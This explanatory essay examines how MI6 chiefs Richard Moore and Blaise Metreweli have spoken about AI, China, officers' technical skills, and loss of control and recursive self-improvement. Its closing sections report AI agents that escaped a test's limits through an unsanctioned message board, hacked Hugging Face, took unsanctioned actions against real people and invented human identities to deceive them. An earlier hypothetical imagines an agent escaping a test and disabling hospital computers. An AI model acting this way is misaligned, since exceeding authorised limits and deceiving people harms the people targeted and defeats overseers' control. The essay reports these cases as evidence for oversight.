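- They keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.
- They write at least 500 questions that the model should decline to answer, and it must decline at least 95% of them.
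- They write another 500 or more that it should answer, including some on Chinese politics and history, and it may decline no more than 5% of those.

The last rule is meant to stop companies from making their models refuse everything political. In practice, DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Since September 2025, China has also required companies to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, which addresses the fakery Moore complained about in the same speech.

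The rules cover generative AI services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The rules would therefore do little to restrain the uses that most concern MI6, such as hacking and foreign propaganda.

### From warnings to hotlines

Moore's farewell speech in Istanbul in September 2025 was warmer towards China and did not mention data traps. Moore said China combined opportunity and threat, and had "a huge and welcome role to play" in climate change, trade and "secure AI". He said Britain wanted a "respectful and constructive" relationship with China.

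But in the same speech, Moore said that Chinese diplomatic support, and Chinese chemicals and electronics for Russian weapons, had prevented Putin from concluding that peace was his best option. This criticism over the war in Ukraine was harsher than anything he said about China in Prague, though his tone on technology had softened. He also raised Chinese interference in Britain.

Three months later, Metreweli devoted one sentence of her first speech to China. She said China would be central to the century's "global transformation", and that MI6 would continue to inform the government about China's rise and what it meant for national security.

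Both speeches came during a bitter argument about whether Britain was too soft on Beijing. Four days before Moore spoke in Istanbul, prosecutors dropped charges against two men who were accused of spying for China and denied it. The director of public prosecutions later said the government had not supplied evidence that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences. Conservative politicians accused ministers of giving up the case to keep good relations with Beijing, which ministers denied. Simon Case, a former head of the civil service, pointed out that intelligence chiefs had been describing the Chinese threat in public for years. The critics mainly blamed the government, but their complaint applies equally to a speech by the MI6 chief that hardly mentions China.

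The chiefs had diplomatic reasons for restraint. The Labour government's policy was to cooperate with China where it could, compete where it needed to and challenge it where it must. Moore's remarks on China in Istanbul follow that formula closely. When Metreweli spoke in December, ministers had yet to decide whether China could build a huge new embassy in London. They approved it in January 2026, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, flew to Beijing the same month.

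Metreweli gave a different reason, saying she would "break with tradition" by skipping the usual tour of global threats and concentrating on Russia. The text supports her, because it never mentions Iran, another of MI6's main priorities. Her single sentence on China is therefore weak evidence that she was sparing China in particular.

She said far more in Doha on 5 December 2026, where she described Chinese laboratories as being at the cutting edge of open-weight AI and said the Chinese government had "a valuable voice" in how the world should manage the technology. "We can, and we must, talk to each other about how to navigate this," she said, as quoted by Lin. She proposed cooperation on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, and testing and evaluation, and a shared understanding that humans must stay in control. Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026)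 noted that she announced no agreement or timetable and still called China a security challenge. She recalled the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where China and Britain both backed a declaration on AI safety, though the declaration did not set up a hotline.

A hotline could help when a government cannot tell an accident from an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's test and starts shutting down British hospital computers. British officials might take it for state sabotage and prepare to retaliate. Chinese officials could call to explain what had happened and how to stop the program. Routinely reporting smaller incidents would help officials on both sides learn whom to call and what to believe.

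The weakness is that a government behind a real attack would also claim it was an accident. Contact also requires the other government to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

China's reaction to other British statements that autumn shows how difficult cooperation would be. In October the Chinese embassy dismissed spying allegations by the head of MI5 as "completely fabricated", according to Global Times' *Chinese embassy rejects MI5 head‘s claims* (2026). In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that China would routinely use AI for hacking by 2028. Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026) reports the reply of Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson. She said that Britain was using hacking allegations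 as a pretext to curb China's AI development, and that this hurt Britain's credibility as a partner on AI security. She also called for new rules made at the United Nations, a much wider forum than a line of communication between two governments.

Chinese coverage of the Doha speech was friendlier, partly because it was selective. *英军情六处掌门人* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), led with China's "important voice" in the future of AI and listed the hotline proposal, but left out her remark about the security challenge. It also reported her saying that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on AI for good, and that work on this had begun.

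Metreweli has a professional reason to make such an offer, because MI6 has long talked in private to governments that ministers find it awkward to meet. She told the Doha audience that she had "felt the value of the quiet channels" to adversaries, who were often just as worried as Britain about how the world was changing. In Prague, Moore had also called for engagement with China and hoped for global coordination on AI. Metreweli added a specific list of things to agree on.

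### Spying on other countries' AI

Moore expected that ministers would increasingly ask MI6 for intelligence on how hostile states use AI in "damaging, reckless and unethical ways". He did not name China in that sentence. In an interview with Politico on the day of the speech, he said there was "absolutely no doubt" that some adversaries would develop AI recklessly.

Global Times' *US, UK demonize China to 'beautify their own dangerous acts'* (2023) answered that the United States and Britain were the first to push AI into warfare and espionage. It also quoted China's ambassador to the UN, who had warned the Security Council that week against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse". The newspaper had a point about espionage, since Moore had just described how MI6 used AI, but he was objecting to recklessness rather than to the use of AI for spying.

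Outsiders can learn a good deal about a foreign AI programme without recruiting agents. Satellites can photograph data centres, trade records may reveal chip purchases, and anyone can test an open-weight model. But these methods are unlikely to reveal whether a government ignored its engineers' warnings, hid an accident or plans to connect an untested system to its weapons. Whether a decision was "reckless" depends on what the people making it knew at the time, and the people who were present are the best source on that.

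The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a vast Soviet programme to make them, hidden inside a civilian organisation. Western governments had suspected some of the sites, but a factory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes biological weapons. The problem is worse with AI, because one data centre can train a medical model and a hacking tool on the same day.

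Agents are less useful for measuring how far ahead a rival is. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles, and most of the evidence that proved them wrong came from satellite photographs. An engineer in one Chinese laboratory may know little about the others, and may exaggerate their own laboratory's progress to seem important. If MI6 passed on an exaggerated report unchecked, ministers could be encouraged to cut corners on safety to catch up.

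An agent could also make the Doha hotline more useful. If Beijing reported an accident, an agent inside the laboratory could tell MI6 whether the account was complete. But if China caught the agent, it might stop answering the hotline.

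## How did Blaise Metreweli change the way MI6 talks about technology?

In her first speech as chief, on 15 December 2025, Blaise Metreweli described technology as a force that is changing who holds power in the world. Her predecessor, Richard Moore, had talked about it mainly as something that helps or hinders spies. Metreweli, who had run MI6's technology branch before she became chief, also said that every officer in the service would have to master technology.

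### From running agents to Q Branch

Metreweli has a degree in anthropology from Cambridge and later studied psychology and AI. She joined MI6 in 1999 and has spent most of her career recruiting and running agents. Her first job was in counter-proliferation, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear and other weapons. In a 2022 interview with the Financial Times, under the pseudonym Ada, she said the job had let her engage with the "really deep science" of nuclear technology. She had also grown close to agents who were risking their lives, according to The Week's *Blaise Metreweli*.

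MI6 lent Metreweli to MI5 from 2021, where she worked against threats from hostile states, including assassination plots and attempts to steal the Covid vaccine (McElvoy, 2026, *Inside the first days of the new MI6 chief*). She then returned to MI6 as Q. Her work included protecting officers' identities and finding ways around China's biometric surveillance, according to Michigan Public's *Britain's MI6 spy agency names first female chief* (2025). Moore said she had spent four years as Q, but that figure must be rounded, because she was still MI5's "Director K" when she gave an interview in December 2021.

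When the UK government announced Metreweli's appointment in June 2025, it put her technology job first in her biography. David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, spoke of a time when "technology is power", and Moore called her "one of our foremost thinkers on technology". In his farewell address three months later, Moore first described her as an intelligence officer "to her core" who understood "the guts of spying", then added, "but more than that, she gets how technology can enable human espionage". He was about to speak of the agents who risk their lives for MI6, and they care more about whether a chief understands spying than whether she understands technology.

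Outsiders disagreed about what Metreweli's appointment meant. Mark Phythian, an emeritus professor of politics at Leicester, wrote in Centrum Balticum that her CV explained it, "first and foremost" her expertise in technology. The Record's *MI6 chief warns 'front line is everywhere'* linked it to a perceived tension between classic human intelligence and data-based methods. In *Britain appoints first female MI6 head, who calls herself a 'self-confessed geek'*, Heuclin (2025) reports that Sir Alex Younger began with her record as an "operational officer", then praised her thinking about "the nexus between man and machine". McElvoy mentions as another influence that Moore had strongly promoted women and wanted to be judged on it. A chief who had only worked in technology would have been a much clearer break with the past.

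### Technology behind every threat

Metreweli took over on 1 October 2025 and gave her speech eleven weeks later. She said advanced technologies would make "every threat and opportunity" faster and larger, and would increasingly "individualise" them. Moore had begun his 2021 speech with a list of hostile states and terrorists, whereas Metreweli described how technology was affecting conflict, power and trust before she turned to Russia.

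Metreweli attributed some threats to causes other than technology. She blamed the war in Ukraine on Vladimir Putin's "historical distortions" and his desire for respect. Some of the Russian tactics she listed, such as arson, are very old, but technology can make them easier to use. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had made contact with Russia's Wagner group through the messaging app Telegram, so Wagner did not need to send anybody to London to recruit him.

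Metreweli said that AI, biotechnology and quantum computing "converge" to create "science-fiction-like tools". Convergence means that progress in one field makes another more powerful. In September 2025, for example, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot, but they also illustrate her worry that "discoveries that cure disease can also create new weapons". The researchers had kept viruses that infect people out of the AI's training data. Quantum computing fits her claim less well, because a computer large enough to break much of today's encryption had not been built when she spoke.

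Metreweli seems to have meant by "individualise" that the methods behind personalised medicine could also be used to target or control particular people. This is plausible for surveillance, which can already track one person's phone. The evidence that personalisation makes propaganda more effective is weaker. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people published eleven days before her speech, found that tailoring a chatbot's arguments to the individual moved opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average.

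She also said that control over these technologies was passing from states to companies, "and sometimes to individuals". In 2022, for example, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. But governments can push back. Anthropic sought more limits on military use of its AI, and the US Defense Department moved to drop the company in March 2026 and declared it a supply-chain risk (Insurance Journal, 2026). Anthropic challenged that label in court.

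Metreweli said that some algorithms were becoming "as powerful as states". She gave no example, and the claim cannot be literally true, since algorithms don't collect taxes or raise armies. She may have been thinking of the software that selects what billions of people see on social media, since few governments can reach as many people. But that power belongs to the companies whose engineers write the software, because the companies can change it.

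Metreweli concluded that the "defining challenge" of the century was not only who has the strongest technologies but "who guides them with the greatest wisdom". In Prague, Moore had promised to "win the race" to master the safe and ethical use of AI. Wisdom is harder for outsiders to compare than progress in a race, because every government thinks its own guidance is wise. Metreweli still used competitive language, saying that MI6 had to "outplay" its opponents.

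### What officers would do with Python

Metreweli wanted mastery of technology "not just in our labs, but in the field, in our tradecraft", and in the mindset of every officer. Officers would become as comfortable with code as with human sources, and as fluent in Python as in other languages. In extracts that the UK government released before the speech, she said officers "must" do this, and some journalists, including Harding in *Britain's new spy chief Blaise Metreweli*, quoted that version. In the published speech she said they "will", which changed the line from an instruction to a forecast.

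Python is a standard tool for analysing data and is still the usual language for AI work. It may be a surprising example because it is more than three decades old, according to Saudi Gazette's *MI6 operating in space between peace and war, says UK spy chief* (2025), a reprinted BBC report. A stronger objection to the example is that AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, while engineers direct it and check the results. An officer who needs a short program can ask for one in plain English.

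Being able to read the program would still help. Suppose an officer has a list of attendees at a conference on missile guidance and a file of 5,000 Chinese citizens who have visited a Russian institute. She asks an AI system to write a program that finds anyone who appears in both. The program flags a delegate called Zhang Wei as having visited the institute.

Nearly 300,000 people in China are named Zhang Wei, or about one in every 4,800. The file would therefore contain about one Zhang Wei by chance, even if the delegate had never been to Russia. The real figure would be higher, because several Chinese names look identical in Roman letters. An officer who can read Python would notice that the program compares only names, and could change it to compare dates of birth as well. An officer who speaks Chinese would distrust the match without looking at the program. A good AI model might flag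 the problem unprompted, but the officer would need to know enough to judge whether the model had fixed it.

One of Metreweli's admirers, a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation who had worked with her, understood her in a similar way. *Human Agency in a Technology-Mediated World*, which the former official wrote for The Cipher Brief, argues that digital literacy is essential, "not because everyone must code", but because everyone must grasp how technology affects the places where they operate and what their adversaries do. For an officer abroad, that might mean knowing which records a phone leaves behind, or why a new false identity looks suspicious at a border.

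Gordon Corera, formerly the BBC's security correspondent, wrote in Engelsberg Ideas that this would be a big change for MI6 because its staff used to pride themselves on their skill with people and felt they could leave technical matters to GCHQ or their own technology branch. He wrote that the transition had not always been easy.

The comparison between Python and foreign languages has limits. The US State Department allows its diplomats about 88 weeks of classes to learn Arabic or Mandarin, while a beginner can learn to read simple Python in a few weeks. AI can translate as well as write code, but it weakens the case for learning Python more than the case for learning Arabic, because Arabic helps an officer with agents in ways that Python doesn't. An officer who speaks Arabic can sit alone with an agent, with no device in the room to record them, and the agent may trust her more for having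 made the effort.

Metreweli did not say how many officers would learn Python, by when, or to what standard. The Record reported that the head of GCHQ had said earlier in 2025 that all of Britain's spies already had AI tools at their workstations. Those tools help in the office, but officers under cover abroad can hardly use them, because they would have to carry a secret government computer through customs.

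### What "human agency" means

Metreweli said her speech was about human agency, a phrase she used in several ways but mostly to mean people's power to choose. "Conflict is not inevitable," she said near the start, and she ended by saying that what defines us is not what we can do but "what we choose to do". On this view, new technology gives people more options, but they are still responsible for what they do with it.

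She also applied the phrase to MI6's own work, describing its deeper contribution as "how we unlock human agency". She had listened to terrorists who explained how to defuse a bomb, and to smugglers who revealed the location of dangerous material because they wanted to protect their children's future. She said that telling MI6 what was really going on was "an important release" for people trapped in authoritarian states.

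This is a flattering way to describe persuading people to break their own country's laws, sometimes at the risk of their lives. Corera notes that officers can now profile and even contact people remotely. In the same speech, Metreweli warned the public about algorithms that "trigger intense reactions, like fear", but she did not explain how MI6 avoids using data to manipulate the people it approaches. One possible test of manipulation is whether an agent would still agree to help if he knew what MI6 had learned about him and how it had used that to win him over.

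Finally, Metreweli used human agency to set a limit on what machines should decide. Technology can "illuminate possibilities", she said, but "only people can decide which path to follow". This is doubtful as a description, because software already decides which card payments to block and which posts people see, usually without human approval. It works better as a rule about who ought to decide. MI6 would have to say which decisions the rule covers, since it would be impractical for an officer to approve every step of a database search.

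The rule is also hard to reconcile with her remark about algorithms as powerful as states. If nobody can control such an algorithm, human choices no longer determine the outcome. Her comments about power shifting to corporations suggest she thought somebody could control it. In that case, "human agency" is less comforting than it sounds, because the choice belongs to a small number of people, many of them at companies, where voters cannot remove them.

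Metreweli widened the subject from the future of spying to how a whole society should live with technology. In Prague, Moore had defended his profession against the idea that AI might make his service obsolete. He called his theme "the human factor", after Graham Greene's novel about MI6, and meant the bond between officer and agent. Metreweli said little about that question beyond promising that AI would support officers' skills. She talked instead about schools teaching children to recognise manipulated information, and asked everyone to check their sources.

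Metreweli's language overlaps with Moore's, however. He had already made the same play on words in Prague, telling his audience that "my agency is dedicated to preserving human agency". McElvoy thought Metreweli was still defending the profession. She read the passage on human judgement as an attempt to calm fears that AI would take work from analysts, and to reassure recruits who wondered whether their careers would be as prestigious as those of their predecessors.

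Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, also appealed to the public on the same day as Metreweli, calling for the "whole nation stepping up", Harding reported. Two such similar appeals within hours of each other look like government policy as much as Metreweli's own philosophy.

### The appeal to wartime sabotage

Metreweli attracted a lot of attention with a remark that had little to do with AI, saying MI6 would act with audacity, "tapping into – if you like – our historical SOE instincts". The Special Operations Executive (SOE) carried out sabotage and supported resistance movements in occupied countries during the Second World War. Corera took the remark as a hint that MI6 was preparing to act more aggressively against Russia, and as a sign of a shift towards "doing things, not just finding things out".

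Dan Lomas disagreed in RUSI's *Is the UK About to See SOE Reborn?*. He pointed out that MI6 took over special operations when SOE closed after the war, but even at their height in the 1950s they were only a fraction of its work. During the war, MI6 had often complained that SOE's sabotage endangered its spying, because explosions drew police to places where agents needed to go unnoticed. Britain also now has the National Cyber Force, in which MI6, GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence work together to disrupt adversaries online. Lomas thought MI6 would continue to have most of its effect by giving good intelligence to others who can act on it.

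His history is a good reason not to expect parachutes and explosives. It is consistent with more digital disruption, which McElvoy expected under Metreweli, including breaking into devices and interfering with adversaries' supply chains. McElvoy had also heard officers complain that MI6 sends ministers plenty of interesting intelligence without a clear idea of what should happen next. Metreweli's statement that "intelligence must drive action" seems to respond to that complaint, and acting on it does not require new saboteurs.

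SOE and British Culture (2025), a Durham University research blog, anticipated the nostalgia in September 2025. It quoted John le Carré's mockery of a service that would rather remember its wartime heroes than its Cold War failures, and raised the question of whether Metreweli would claim the same heritage.

### How much was new

Lomas also thought the speech covered much the same ground as those of earlier chiefs, and there is plenty of evidence for this. In 2018 Younger spoke of the "exponential pace of technological change" and said MI6 needed to master covert action "in the digital age". DW's *UK spy chief* (2021) reported that Moore named AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology together that year, and the BBC quoted him as calling new technology "a white-hot focus" for MI6. Even the wider claim about society had a precedent at GCHQ. Phythian quotes its director, Jeremy Fleming, as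 saying in 2022 that technology had become "a battleground for control, values and influence".

Metreweli's clearest addition was to expect officers who run agents to understand code themselves. Moore's main response to new technology in 2021 was to bring in outside companies, and Metreweli kept those partnerships. She also changed the emphasis, though some of that may not last, because a new chief's first speech invites grand themes. She took no questions afterwards, which McElvoy says surprised journalists there, so nobody could ask which algorithms she meant.

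Other intelligence chiefs soon used some of the same language. In 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, Fleming's successor at GCHQ, used a phrase from Metreweli's speech when she said Britain was in "a space between peace and war" (Newsday). The CIA's director went much further in a speech in Washington on 30 June, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026). The table uses quotations from Insurance Journal and from FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*.

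| Subject | Metreweli, December 2025 | Ratcliffe, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | "rewriting the reality of conflict" | "rewriting the reality of conflict" |
| Officers | "as comfortable with lines of code as we are with human sources" | "just as comfortable handling lines of code" as "human assets and sources" |
| AI | "a domain in which we will excel" | "a domain in which the CIA must excel" |
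| Decisions | "only people can decide which path to follow" | "only people can decide which is the right way to go" |

The similarity is too close to be a coincidence, and most likely Ratcliffe or his speechwriters had read her text. Metreweli may also have borrowed from Ratcliffe. Moore said in Istanbul that Ratcliffe had told him "You guys can really hustle," and three months later Metreweli said MI6 was at its best "when we're hustling".

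Ratcliffe used the words for a different purpose, however. Metreweli had said that every algorithmic decision affects the safety of officers and agents as well as Britain's strategic advantage. Ratcliffe mentioned strategic advantage and national security, and compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", but he mainly talked about speed. He said the CIA had made about 400 technology purchases in six months and could not wait for "a risk-free approach".

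## Do MI6's chiefs see advanced AI as a danger in itself?

Until Metreweli spoke in Doha on 5 December 2026, MI6's chiefs generally talked about AI as if its danger depended largely on who had it. Ratcliffe took a similar view when he compared AI to nuclear weapons to argue that the CIA should acquire it faster. In Doha, Metreweli warned that AI's capabilities might "surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them".

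People who call AI dangerous can mean different things. A hostile state may use it, for example to flood another country with fake videos before an election. Criminals or terrorists may use it to do something that once took a government's resources, such as making a biological weapon. An AI system may also do harm that nobody asked for and that its builders may be unable to stop, which researchers call loss of control. Spies can help against states and terrorists by finding out what they plan, but they can do less about loss of control because there may be no enemy whose plans they could discover.

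| Date and speaker | Hostile states | Criminals or terrorists | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021, Moore | Rivals "pouring money and ambition" into AI | None | None |
| July 2023, Moore | Propaganda; "damaging, reckless and unethical" uses | None | Only that nobody can be sure where AI will lead |
| September 2025, Moore | None | None | None |
| December 2025, Metreweli | Technology making every threat faster and larger | Power passing "sometimes to individuals" | None |
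| December 2026, Metreweli | Russian manipulation of individuals with AI | Chemical, biological and autonomous weapons; attacks on infrastructure and cryptography | AI outgrowing human oversight |

### Moore's race for safe AI

In Prague, Moore talked mostly about other governments. He said authoritarian regimes were using AI to hide their intentions behind propaganda, and that AI was opening up "vast new terrains for fake news".

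Two of his remarks could be mistaken for warnings about AI itself. He expected machines to improve "with startling speed", but said so while explaining what would be left for human agents to do. He also admitted that "we cannot, in all honesty, be sure" where AI's advance would lead, and followed that with a call to "strike out in a spirit of optimism".

He also said MI6 and its allies intended to "win the race to master the ethical and safe use of AI", and he hoped for "agreement on global coordination". These aims are in tension because testing takes time, and delay makes a race harder to win.

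Suppose one country's AI is seven months ahead of another's, about the average lead that Epoch AI calculated for the US over China. If the leader spends an extra six months testing a model before using it, its lead shrinks to one month. If the other country normally spends two months on tests and skips them, the leader is now a month behind. Both governments might prefer everyone to test carefully, yet each might still decide not to do so itself. An agreement would help only if each side could find out whether the other was keeping to it. MI6 could help with that, though Moore did not make the connection.

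Some of the conflict disappears if his promise is read to mean that he wanted to win a race for safe use, not for the most powerful model. If a British laboratory found a reliable way to stop AI systems from breaking into computers without permission, Britain would gain by giving it to China, since an accident there could do damage in Britain. But MI6 was also using AI against Russia's weapons suppliers, and it would not share those methods outside a small circle of allies.

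### Silence in 2025

Within four months of Moore's Prague speech, the British government was using stronger language than his. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain, China and others backed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and that also mentioned problems of control. After that, an MI6 chief who wanted to raise the subject could have quoted the government's own declaration.

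Neither of the 2025 speeches presents advanced AI as a danger in itself. Moore mentioned AI three times in Istanbul, and came closest to a warning when he expressed hope that China would help with "secure AI". Metreweli said much more about technology that December, including her remark about algorithms "as powerful as states", but she was discussing which people and companies hold power. She did not suggest that an AI system might act against its developers' wishes.

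The government had shifted its emphasis too. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and stressed misuse, such as cyber-attacks and help with making weapons. AISI kept studying loss of control, but ministers no longer put it first.

### What Metreweli said in Doha

Metreweli named conflict, technology and the erosion of trust as three forces at work in the world. She said "exponential technological change" had great potential for good but was speeding up every threat, much as she had said a year earlier.

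She then raised a new worry, that governments can easily misread each other because hostile acts short of war have no agreed rules. If "increasingly available and autonomous tools, trained in this time of tension" were added, she said, the world might face "unprecedented danger". She did not explain why training the tools at such a time matters. They might learn to expect hostility, or frightened governments might build them in a hurry.

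Automated systems can make a bad situation worse without anyone intending it. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to one another. Two countries' automated cyber defences could conceivably react to each other in a similar way, with less chance of a quick recovery.

She then turned to "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks", which MI6 was tracking with its partners. A Reuters report published by The Straits Times quotes her as saying that AI might "accelerate access to the development of chemical, biological, or autonomous weapons". Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026), from Agence France-Presse (AFP), has "access to or the development of". The extra "or" slightly changes the meaning, because Reuters' wording suggests people who could not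 otherwise develop such weapons, while AFP's also covers governments that already can.

The Associated Press attributes these dangers to "rogue actors", but that is its paraphrase, and Metreweli names no one in the sentence it quotes. Elsewhere in the speech, she said MI6 was watching how both states and rogue actors abuse AI. The table follows the Associated Press in listing the weapons under terrorists, but some of them could equally belong under hostile states.

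Her list also included attacks on critical national infrastructure, such as power and water, and on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. According to Newsday, the AI industry and the US National Security Agency had warned that same week that AI could undermine the defences that protect online banking and sensitive government information. This is also a risk for MI6, because anyone who broke the encryption that protects Silent Courier might be able to read old messages as well as new ones, including those from people who have since become agents.

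Metreweli described the cyber threat as already under way. She said AI had found flaws that defenders were racing to fix before attackers could exploit them, and that people should expect "broad, complex cyber disruption". She asked every state, business and individual to follow their national cyber security guidance.

The warning became topical after a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which handles British benefits, left some services offline a week later. Newsday reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had revealed the attack to be "AI-enabled". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he is more cautious, saying that investigations were continuing and that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools.

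Metreweli raised the risk of losing control of AI when she discussed its "unprecedented leaps" in capability. "With imminent recursive self-improvement", she said, the world needed mechanisms to keep AI from outgrowing human oversight. She spoke of the need to "retain human sovereignty", applying to humanity a word that normally describes a country's independence.

She asked developers to open their laboratories and technology to testing and to keep humans involved in all key decisions. She said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on "AI for Good", and she proposed crisis hotlines with China. She expected regulation to lag behind the technology, so she wanted people to develop an "adaptive moral framework" without waiting "to be compelled". Moral frameworks are hard to inspect, and she did not say what should happen to a company that ignored one.

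"No nation can make this exponential tech safe alone," Metreweli said in remarks that Pylas and Eastwood reported. Moore had wanted Britain and its allies to win. Metreweli thought winning would not be enough, because a model released anywhere "can pose a risk everywhere". This is most obviously true of open-weight models. Once people have downloaded one, its developer cannot recall it, and users can often strip out its safeguards.

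Metreweli said MI6 knew about the peril partly because it was "with the labs", which gave it an "unusual and privileged view". The labs see new capabilities first, but they also compete for investment and benefit when governments think their products are very important. An intelligence officer would normally ask what a source stands to gain. Metreweli did not say how much of MI6's view comes from the labs and how much from agents or AISI's tests.

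### What recursive self-improvement means

Five days before the speech, AISI published its *Technical primer* on the subject. AI companies increasingly use their own systems to build the next ones. AI agents write and run code, repair the software that researchers depend on and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

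AISI calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation". Better AI can do more research, which in turn can produce better AI. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of this process, with no need for human intervention.

A hypothetical example shows why that worries people whose job is oversight. A company takes 12 months to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. Independent testers need three months for every model. At first, they finish nine months before the next model arrives. When development takes three months, they finish on the day the next model arrives. One generation later, the next model arrives when they are halfway through testing.

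The speed-up might also reach a limit. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people still did the other 10% at their old pace, a 12-month project would take just over a month, however clever the AI became. But that is still too fast for the testers in the example. AI could therefore develop faster than people can oversee it even if it never achieves full recursive self-improvement, so Metreweli's case for better oversight does not depend on that being close.

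AISI warned of the same problem without giving numbers. Faster progress could bring forward dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and leave too little time to measure them, assess the risks and develop protections. Each generation of AI would also do more to shape the next. But AISI wrote that it was uncertain how far and how fast automation would go, and that there were reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. It also set out what evidence would help governments and the public keep track, which suggests that they did not yet have enough.

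There is already some evidence that AI can automate part of AI research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% a few months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

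If AI did that 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also helps people with the other 74% and lets them run experiments they would not otherwise have tried.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its November 2026 report. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to three times. It thought AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, wrote that a "naive extrapolation" put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but added that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks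 could still appear.

### How soon is "imminent"?

Metreweli's word, "imminent", is stronger than anything in AISI's account. GovAI reports that some experts think full automation could come "within the next few years". According to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that the world could be approaching a point where AI development involves little or no human work. Metreweli used "imminent" in passing, as if her listeners already agreed that this was coming and only needed to decide what to do.

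She may have been using the term more loosely than AISI does. If recursive self-improvement just means AI helping to build better AI, it had already begun when she called it "imminent". If it means research done without people, then according to AISI nobody knew whether or when it would happen.

British intelligence analysts avoid this sort of vagueness by using a fixed scale on which, for example, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75% and "realistic possibility" means a little less than half. "Imminent" is not on the scale. If analysts reported that full automation was likely within two years, ministers could plan for it and, after two years, check the forecast. Speeches are meant to persuade and do not have to meet that standard, but listeners may reasonably assume that a chief of MI6 has secret grounds for saying "imminent". The evidence she mentioned was MI6's closeness to the laboratories,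 but the laboratories have published a good deal of such evidence themselves.

### Why the language changed

The change of chief is the weakest explanation, though also the simplest. Metreweli had studied AI and run MI6's technology branch, so she was more likely than most chiefs to use a phrase such as "recursive self-improvement". But she had the same background in December 2025, when she said nothing about loss of control. Moore also became more worried after he retired and called for slower AI development, although his main concern was hacking.

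Between her two speeches, AI had become more capable, and in several cases in 2026 AI agents had done things that nobody had authorised. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised one case with the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She wrote that in July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. She asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

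The British government had its own incident the same month, described in AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI was testing AI agents on a cyber security challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

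Some of the AI agents in AISI's test invented human identities and used them to deceive people. MI6 officers use similar methods when they travel under false names and persuade strangers to help them.

These incidents are evidence that agents can exceed their instructions and that their overseers may not notice immediately. They are weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, since none of the agents was building its own successor. AISI had deliberately loosened the usual restrictions, so ten in 122 is not the rate to expect from a commercial product.

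People in the AI industry were also publicly warning of the danger. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, partly because the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If MI6 was spending time with AI labs, it was presumably hearing such views in private too.

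AISI's position had changed by 12 October, when it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wrote that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier AI, and that risks were now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". This is an argument for Metreweli's request that companies open their laboratories, because testing a model just before its release may come too late if the company has already been using it for months to design the next one.

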